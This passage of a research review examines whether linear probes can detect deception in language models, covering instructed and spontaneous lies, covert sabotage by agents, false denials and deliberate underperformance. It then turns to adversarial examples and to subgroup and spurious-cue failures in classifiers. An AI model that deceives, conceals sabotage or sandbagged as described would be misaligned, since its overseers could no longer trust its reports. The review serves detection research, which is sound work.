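In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) goes further and rejects the hypothesis that models represent deception along a single direction. The study covers four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and three datasets. In the first dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second contains role-play, and the third contains MASK examples in which an answer contradicts the model's belief.

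Kumar's ordinary logistic probe uses only one direction in the activations, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the factual questions. Kumar argues against a single direction partly because a classifier using only the first principal component reached just 0.61 to 0.80 on the same data, while five components gave at least 0.91. This doesn't count against a single direction, because the first principal component needn't be the direction that separates the classes.

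Another test could hardly have found a shared direction. Kumar subtracted honest activation vectors from deceptive ones, measured how much these differences varied along their principal components, and repeated this after reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences. No component varied more in the real data than in the altered data. However, a consistent deception direction makes this test less likely to find anything, because reversing signs adds variation along that direction. For example, if every difference is close to (1, 0), the real differences vary very little, but reversing half of them moves that half close to (−1, 0) and increases the variation.

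The failures of transfer are stronger evidence. Within each dataset, every probe scored at least 0.982. Across datasets, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
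| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Factual questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

A probe that had found a general deception direction should have done well in every row. On MASK, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.147, which means that an honest answer outscored a deceptive one about 85 per cent of the time. The scores still contain information about deception in MASK, because reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.853, whereas uninformative scores would give about 0.5.

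A shared feature can exist even when a probe's ranking reverses. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation vector tracks deception and the second tracks a confident tone:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Second dataset | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |

A probe that uses the difference between the class averages in the first dataset has the direction (1, 3). In the second dataset, it gives deceptive answers a score of 1 and honest answers a score of 9, so its AUROC is 0. Yet the first coordinate separates the classes in both datasets. Pooling the datasets gives averages of (1, 1.5) for deceptive answers and (0, 1.5) for honest ones, and their difference, (1, 0), is the shared direction. Tone alone could also produce a reversal, so a reversal doesn't prove that a shared feature exists.

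Kumar checked whether the probes failed because different datasets need different layers. Retraining the probes at the test dataset's best layer didn't improve average transfer. However, the check is hard to rely on because its reported averages before retraining (0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model) don't match those in the transfer table (0.575 and 0.418).

The labels are also a problem. Depending on the model, 29 to 41 per cent of the answers to factual questions that were labelled deceptive contained the correct answer. The probes detected these as easily as the real lies, so they were detecting the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. MASK instead labels an answer deceptive when it contradicts the model's belief.

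The probes also performed worse when the writing style changed. When the 27B model had to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, among other styles, their average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar reports that training on four of the styles raised it to 0.983 on four others, and concludes that narrow training data had caused the drop. But this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe without any style training already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer.

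### Spontaneous and instructed deception

Spontaneous deception, which nobody has asked for, matters more than instructed deception. Luikham compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using prompts that all contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, either by fabricating something or by omitting the truth. The spontaneous prompts only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

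Probes transferred much better here than in Kumar's study. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. A probe trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart transferred poorly to the spontaneous set, where it recognised 99.5 per cent of the honest answers but only 16 per cent of the fabrications and 39 per cent of the omissions.

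Over the answer tokens, the directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Each setting had its own honest answers, so a shared baseline can't explain this similarity, though it might explain the similarity between the harmfulness directions in Qwen2. But the prompts had the same format in both settings, so there were fewer irrelevant differences that could make a probe fail. Some of the failures in Kumar's table may come from such differences rather than from the kind of deception.

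Luikham also steered the model. Subtracting the instructed direction for fabrication turned 97 per cent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86 per cent for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35 per cent for random directions. Adding the instructed direction to the spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Adding the spontaneous direction to honest instructed prompts raised it only from 0 to 22.

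These steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where those for the two settings were almost at right angles. As with the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared, very different directions can still change the same behaviour. The experiment covers one model and artificial scenarios, but it gives causal evidence that the two settings have something in common.

### Three explanations and their predictions

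Detectors may transfer poorly because the kinds of deception have no common feature. Even if they have one, a probe trained on a single kind may use something else that works equally well on its training data. The datasets may also label different properties "deceptive", in which case we should not expect any probe to transfer.

Training one probe on many kinds at once helps to distinguish these explanations, provided that the researchers also test it on a kind they left out:

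| Explanation | Test on familiar kinds | Test on a kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| No shared feature | can succeed by combining separate features | fails, unless the new kind resembles a familiar one |
| A shared feature that narrow data miss | succeeds | succeeds more often as the training data become more varied |
| Datasets that label different things | succeeds if one direction can fit all the labels | succeeds only where the label has the same meaning |

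### What happens when probes train on many kinds

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes transferred well between these types but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

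Ying and colleagues conclude that a general deception direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data missed it. Poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't rule out such a direction. But they tested the pooled probe on new examples of familiar kinds of deception, and a probe that used a weighted sum of separate features could also classify those examples correctly.

Another of their datasets shows how labels can reverse what a probe learns. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and is labeled a lie. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as we would expect if it had learned to give true statements a high score.

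*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the more demanding test, which used a set of instruction pairs and five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of models' lies and honest answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of the six sets scored an average of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five sets averaged 0.850 on the sixth, or 0.915 without one especially difficult dataset. This improvement supports the second explanation, but pooling five sets also gives a probe more training examples, so variety may not be the only cause.

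In the difficult dataset, the model answers a hazardous question with "I do not know the answer", which is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, with the same denial written after each. Among identically worded denials, this direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, but did no better than random directions in Gemma. Detecting this kind of lie seems to depend more on what the model knows than on any general sign of deceit.

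They also built directions without labelled lies, by subtracting the average activations for honest roles from those for deceptive roles. One averaged 0.916 across the six sets in Llama, well above the probes trained on a single set, but did worse than those probes in Qwen. When the researchers left out the difficult dataset, a direction built from flattering and unflattering roles did even better in Llama, although none of those roles was deceptive. A direction that ranks lies correctly in many datasets may therefore not represent deception.

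In the largest recent test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of datasets, then tested the probes on agents secretly carrying out a second, harmful task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, although the training data consisted mostly of simple conversations. Some of the probes were small neural networks, but on most of the larger models linear probes scored within 0.05 of them.

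The method also made the kinds of deception more alike. In the first set of environments, the researchers asked the agent after each action whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested. They inserted the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores. The probe therefore had to detect a false "No", whatever the sabotage involved. About three quarters of its training transcripts also contained a follow-up question. The results are good evidence that false denials share a signal, but false denials are only one kind of deception.

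Variety mattered less than the second explanation suggests. With about 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005, while adding transcripts improved it. This may be because the families share a common format, so each adds less to the others.

A smaller experiment shows more directly how a probe can miss a signal that is present. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. When they restricted the probe to about 15 principal components, chosen with the help of labelled test examples, the scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83, although the probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. When a language model instead chose the components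 from descriptions, without test labels, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Both kinds of deception therefore had a useful signal, but it was much harder to find for underperformance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that more training data can make transfer worse, plausibly because the probe fits one type of lie more closely.

Better labels don't entirely fix poor transfer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were denying. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models whose written reasoning does reveal the hidden belief. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted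 to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better on seven of these models and one of their own, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at maths in English and to deny it. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which suggests that the model hadn't always represented its denial as false.

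The second explanation has the most support for false statements and denials, because pooled probes work on datasets they weren't trained on. The third explains some of the reversals and the results on the dataset in which a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. The first remains possible for omission and deliberate underperformance, which these tests include less often and which have given some of the weakest results.

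Even successful transfer doesn't show that the model uses the direction a probe has found. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their general direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, while steering along most of the single-domain directions increased it. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower directions, and that these are what affect the model's behavior. The general direction would then resemble the direction (1, 1) in the network for "exactly one is on", which separates the class perfectly although the two members of the class activate different units.

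## When grouping fails

A network that adds up weak cues can fail when many of them change slightly at once. A network with a separate detector for each subclass can miss a whole subclass. One that only compares classes must assign a label to an input that belongs to none of them. A network can also base its label on an attribute that merely accompanies a class. Trained networks fail in all these ways, but it is often hard to prove which mechanism caused a particular error.

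### Many small changes add up

Suppose that a network computes a score from 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. We raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01, so together they raise it by

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

When all the changes push the score the same way, the score shifts by the size of each change, times the number of inputs, times the average size of the weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. If each input normally varies by 0.3, independently of the others, the score normally varies by about 9.5. Moving every input by a thirtieth of its normal variation, all pushing the score the same way, then shifts the score by more than its normal variation. Pooling works well despite random noise and a few missing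 cues, but it doesn't protect against changes that all push the same way.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network mislabel it. Early explanations blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is the opposite, because networks behave too much like weighted sums. Their attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss L:

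x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

For a two-class linear classifier, no other change within the limit does more damage. One such classifier mislabelled 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s, but 99 per cent once they were altered with an ε of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

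The attack treats the deep network as if it were linear, so its success supports the linear explanation. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as we would expect if random changes cancel out. Networks trained that way still got 86 to 90 per cent of the altered digits wrong. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

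*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a rival. The linear explanation doesn't account for why a network would give weight to patterns that people can't see.

### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit patterns that also help to classify ordinary images. They call these patterns non-robust features, meaning attributes of the input that predict the label, although a small change to the input can reverse that connection.

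"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the photograph slightly so that a trained network chose that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network only on these pictures and labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent correctly. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary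 photographs of the assigned class.

This doesn't prove that every adversarial example works that way. Ilyas and colleagues cite some, made by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the patterns are useful. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), the objection is that they help networks that learn from labels but not networks trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test photographs on which such patterns mislead ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks do better on these photographs.

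Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found evidence for two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and tested whether attacks on the original also affected the copies. An attack that uses a real pattern in the data should affect the copies, while an adversarial bug, their term for an attack that exploits an accident of the original's weights, should not.

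When no pixel could change by more than 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40 per cent of successful attacks were close to being bugs, meaning that they changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With a limit of 8/255, the share fell to 0.2 per cent. Crawford and colleagues also made examples designed not to affect the copies. Random flips, crops and colour changes restored the right label for 86 per cent of these, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label after the same changes. A network trained on the bug-like examples, with random target labels, scored only 11.3 per cent on normal photographs. Most strong attacks therefore seem to exploit useful but brittle patterns, while many weak ones seem to exploit a different weakness.

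Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using brittle patterns, can lower its accuracy on clean images while raising it on corrupted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five collections of small medical images. On tissue images, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent, but it raised average accuracy from 24.9 to 45.8 per cent when the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. Four of the five collections showed this trade-off, all except a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia.

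### Interference inside the network

A more recent explanation is that when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, evidence for one class can change the logit of another. Suppose a layer has only two neurons for four classes. Evidence for "dog" adds to the activation vector along (1, 0), "cat" along (0, 1), "truck" along (−1, 0) and "ship" along (0, −1), and the readout uses the same directions. An input with 0.6 units of dog evidence and 0.5 of cat evidence has the vector (0.6, 0.5), so its label is "dog". Adding 0.2 units of truck evidence changes the vector to (0.4, 0.5) and the label to "cat", although the evidence for dog is still the strongest. With four neurons, each class could have its own perpendicular direction, and the truck evidence would not affect the dog or cat logit.

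Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks. They calculated the best attack from the class directions, and it had cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 with the attacks that a standard search found. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

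That last result doesn't carry over directly to photographs. In the small networks, every input is evidence for some class, and an attack counts only if the true answer stays the same, so attacks can exploit only interference. A single pixel in a photograph isn't evidence for a class in this way. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the readout. When that layer had two units, the class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Interference is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, as Stevinson and colleagues conclude, but it isn't necessary.

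Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, increasing superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to control superposition in a full-sized network, so in ResNet18 they tested only the effect of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as evidence of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

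*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for the best attack doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. It adds that the results for deep networks are correlations involving the readout, not tests on features recovered from earlier layers. Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation, but the main candidates are compatible. Many small changes can add up, some of them can exploit brittle patterns that predict the label, and overlapping directions can let evidence for unrelated classes contribute.

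### Rare subclasses

In a disjunctive class, one detector can be much weaker than the others. Suppose the network with h₁ and h₂ was trained on few members of the second kind, so its output is h₁ + 0.3h₂ and the threshold for the label is 0.5. It then misses every member of that kind. If they make up 5 per cent of the class, the network still labels 95 per cent of all members correctly, so the failure is hard to see in the average.

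In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification. The data contain unlabelled subclasses, and a model can perform much worse on some of them than it does overall. Their most troubling example is a network that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

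The network was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Its AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. (If all three figures had used the same comparison images, the overall AUROC would be about 0.91, so the images probably differed.) Because 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

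Rarity and subtlety had similar effects on a network for detecting hip fractures. It detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of those in the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13 per cent of the total, and 90.0 per cent of subtle ones, which made up 6 per cent.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax network's last-layer activations with k-means to see whether the subclasses were separate inside the network. In a cluster with few errors, 84 per cent of cases had drains, compared with 17 per cent in a cluster with many errors. This is consistent with separate detectors, but a single collapsed-lung feature that responds more weakly without a drain could produce the same clusters. The method failed to separate the known subclasses in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

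Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a more elaborate form of clustering to a network that detects enlarged hearts. They described each X-ray with the activations of CLIP, added the network's own prediction, and fitted a mixture of clusters to the result, which gave 15 groups. The network's accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87 overall but ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups. Accuracy varied less, from 0.80 to 0.94, across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and race.

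One of the 15 groups had a disproportionate share of men with a high body mass index. The network's accuracy in this group was 0.89, slightly above average, but it detected only about 10 per cent of the enlarged hearts. It was still usually right because most people in the group had normal hearts and it classified nearly everyone as normal.

Some of these gaps come from the method. The groups depend partly on the network's predictions, so a group with low scores will contain few detections almost by definition. In the least accurate group, by contrast, the network labelled nearly everyone as having an enlarged heart. Only that group differed significantly from the rest in AUROC, which needs no threshold.

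Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on subgroups they created by adding a bright line, a hospital tag or both to some X-rays. The clustering separated all four combinations, including X-rays with neither mark. In the original data, one weak group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining to protect that group raised balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent, though only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Methods that protect weak groups usually assume someone has already identified them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses this problem for hospitals that lack the patient records needed to define groups.

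### Inputs from no known class

Softmax only compares the listed classes, so an input that belongs to none of them is still assigned to the class with the highest logit. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are −5, −9 and −9, "cat" gets a probability of 96 per cent, the same as it would with logits of 9, 5 and 5. A high probability for "cat" therefore shows only that its logit was well above the others, and the input may not resemble a cat.

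An unfamiliar input can even get more confidence than a typical member. Suppose that cats have an average activation vector of (3, 0) and dogs of (0, 3), and that the readout uses these averages as its weights, as in neural collapse. A typical cat gets logits of 9 and 0. An unfamiliar input at (9, 5) gets logits of 27 and 15, a wider gap. But its distance from the cat average is

√(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8

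If nearly all real cats lie within a distance of 1 from their average, a distance limit would reject this input. Unlike softmax, a distance limit tests whether the input is close to any known class. But it can work only if the layer represents what is unusual about the input. An unfamiliar object that activates the same features as a cat would land at (3, 0) and pass.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, gave two ImageNet classifiers 100 microscope images and 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. ImageNet has no class for either. The classifiers spread each set over many unrelated labels. The most common label covered only 12 to 22 per cent of the images in a set, and the top five together covered 37 to 63 per cent. For cats, dogs and cars, the top five covered 89 to 99 per cent once the researchers had merged breeds and car types.

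They also measured how consistent the activations were. For each set, they averaged the last-layer activations of reference images and divided by the total, which gave a "blueprint" Q whose entries add up to 1. They did the same for a single image to get P, and compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P log(P/Q)

If the blueprint for two neurons is (0.5, 0.5), an image with the same proportions has a difference score of 0, and an image with (0.9, 0.1) has a score of 0.37. Rangoli and microscope images differed from their own blueprints much more than images of cats, dogs and cars did. The networks therefore did not group the rangoli or microscope images compactly, even though people see each set as a clear category.

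This isn't yet a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which would compare a single image with the blueprints of the known classes and reject it if the difference exceeded some limit. Ponde and colleagues report no error rates for such a test. Dividing by the total also discards how strongly an image activates the layer, so a faint version of a normal pattern looks normal.

The blueprints did reveal a change among road scenes. Turkish scenes were consistently further from a blueprint of Indian roads than new Indian scenes were, but sleeping and standing cats were about equally close to a blueprint of sleeping cats. The Turkish and Indian pictures came from separate collections, so cameras or viewpoint may have contributed to the difference, along with vehicles and vegetation. A large distance shows that the inputs have changed, but the network may still label them correctly.

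Average distance can also fail to show a difference that matters. In two language models, sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare were over 1.4 times as far from each other as from sentences of their own kind. For hateful and other tweets about an election, the ratio was 1.01. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the models hardly separate the two kinds of tweet. But one of the models has 2,880 dimensions, so a probe could find a difference along a single direction that would barely affect the average distance.

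### When a cue decides without the object

A spurious cue, such as a chest drain, often accompanies a class in the training data but doesn't make something a member of that class. A network that pools cues adds spurious ones to the score along with the rest. Suppose a bird's shape adds 1.0 to the score for "waterbird", water in the background adds 1.5, and the network answers "waterbird" when the score is above 1.2. It labels waterbirds on water and land birds on land correctly. But a waterbird on land scores only 1.0 and a land bird on water scores 1.5, so it gets both wrong. Spurious cues also raised the score for "ox" in the pictures without oxen that Dreyer and colleagues generated.

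Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied two datasets built to contain spurious cues. Waterbirds links types of bird to backgrounds, and UrbanCars links types of car to both a background and an accompanying object. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 96.8 per cent on Waterbirds and 94.7 per cent on UrbanCars. On the worst combination of class and cue, accuracy was 75.8 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.7 per cent on UrbanCars.

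They then investigated how far into a network a cue's effect can still be undone at the place where the cue appeared. They ran the network on a picture with the cue and on a matching picture without it. At one layer at a time, they copied the activations at the cue's location from the run without the cue into the run with it, and let the remaining layers continue. The measure is the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

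(logit with cue − logit after copying) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

If the logit is 8 with the cue and 3 without it, a logit of 4 after copying gives 0.8. A logit of 7.5 gives 0.1, so the cue still has most of its effect even though its local representation is gone.

Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which the cue had a clear effect on the logit. In 86 to 93 per cent of these cases, depending on the data and network, the measure fell to a low level and stayed there over several layers. The low stretch typically began 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had spread to other locations before the measure fell.

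This effect, called "lock-in", is reversible, since copying the activations at every location from the run without the cue would necessarily produce that run's logit. Removing the cue's information from its original location no longer suffices because the information has moved. A researcher who tried this removal only in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the background.

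Wang and Lu also trained a module that rebuilds the activations at the cue's location at a layer before lock-in. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 75.8 | 94.7 | 47.7 |
| Training that focuses on the worst group | 95.0 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 68.9 |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 94.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 63.8 |
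| Rebuilding activations before lock-in | 96.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 77.3 |

The module did best on the worst groups and lowered average accuracy only slightly. However, someone has to specify where the cue is in every picture, so the module can't handle a cue that nobody has noticed.

### Would a single shared feature be safer?

A class with one shared feature would be easier to monitor. Researchers could track one number, check that it is high for every known subclass, and look for members where it is low. With ten separate detectors, they would have to find all ten first, and a detector they missed could fail without anyone noticing.

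One error in a shared feature can affect the whole class. Suppose that every detector has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty and that a faulty detector misses everything it should find. With one detector for the class, there is a 5 per cent chance of missing every member. With ten independent detectors for ten equal subclasses, there is a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one subclass, but almost no chance of missing all ten. The expected share of missed members is 5 per cent either way, but with separate detectors, failures are more frequent and usually smaller.

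Shortcuts can spread in the same way. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's network, dog pictures shared a feature that tracked a coloured patch, so the network failed when the colours changed. Separate detectors limit such damage only if they don't make the same mistake. If every breed detector relies on grass, they will all fail on dogs photographed indoors. Even separate networks can share weaknesses. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, the stronger attacks nearly always affected the copies too.

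A shared feature also gives no protection against many small changes. If the sum of the 1,000 inputs goes into one neuron that all members of the class activate, the same attack still raises that neuron's input by 10. Protection depends more on which cues feed the neuron and how much its direction overlaps with others. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class in their small networks to keep a direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the inputs for that class. A network can't do this for every class if it has fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18, for example, has 512 units before its readout and 1,000 ImageNet classes.

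Monitoring a shared feature would also require a probe that tracks that feature. A probe can easily track something else, as shown by the deception detectors that work on one kind of lie and fail on another. Even a correct probe would miss any member of the group that doesn't activate the feature.

A network can combine both designs, as the stripe network with neuron C does. Monitoring C alone would be enough to follow the class as a whole, but finding a weak subclass would still require testing the detectors for the two stripes separately.
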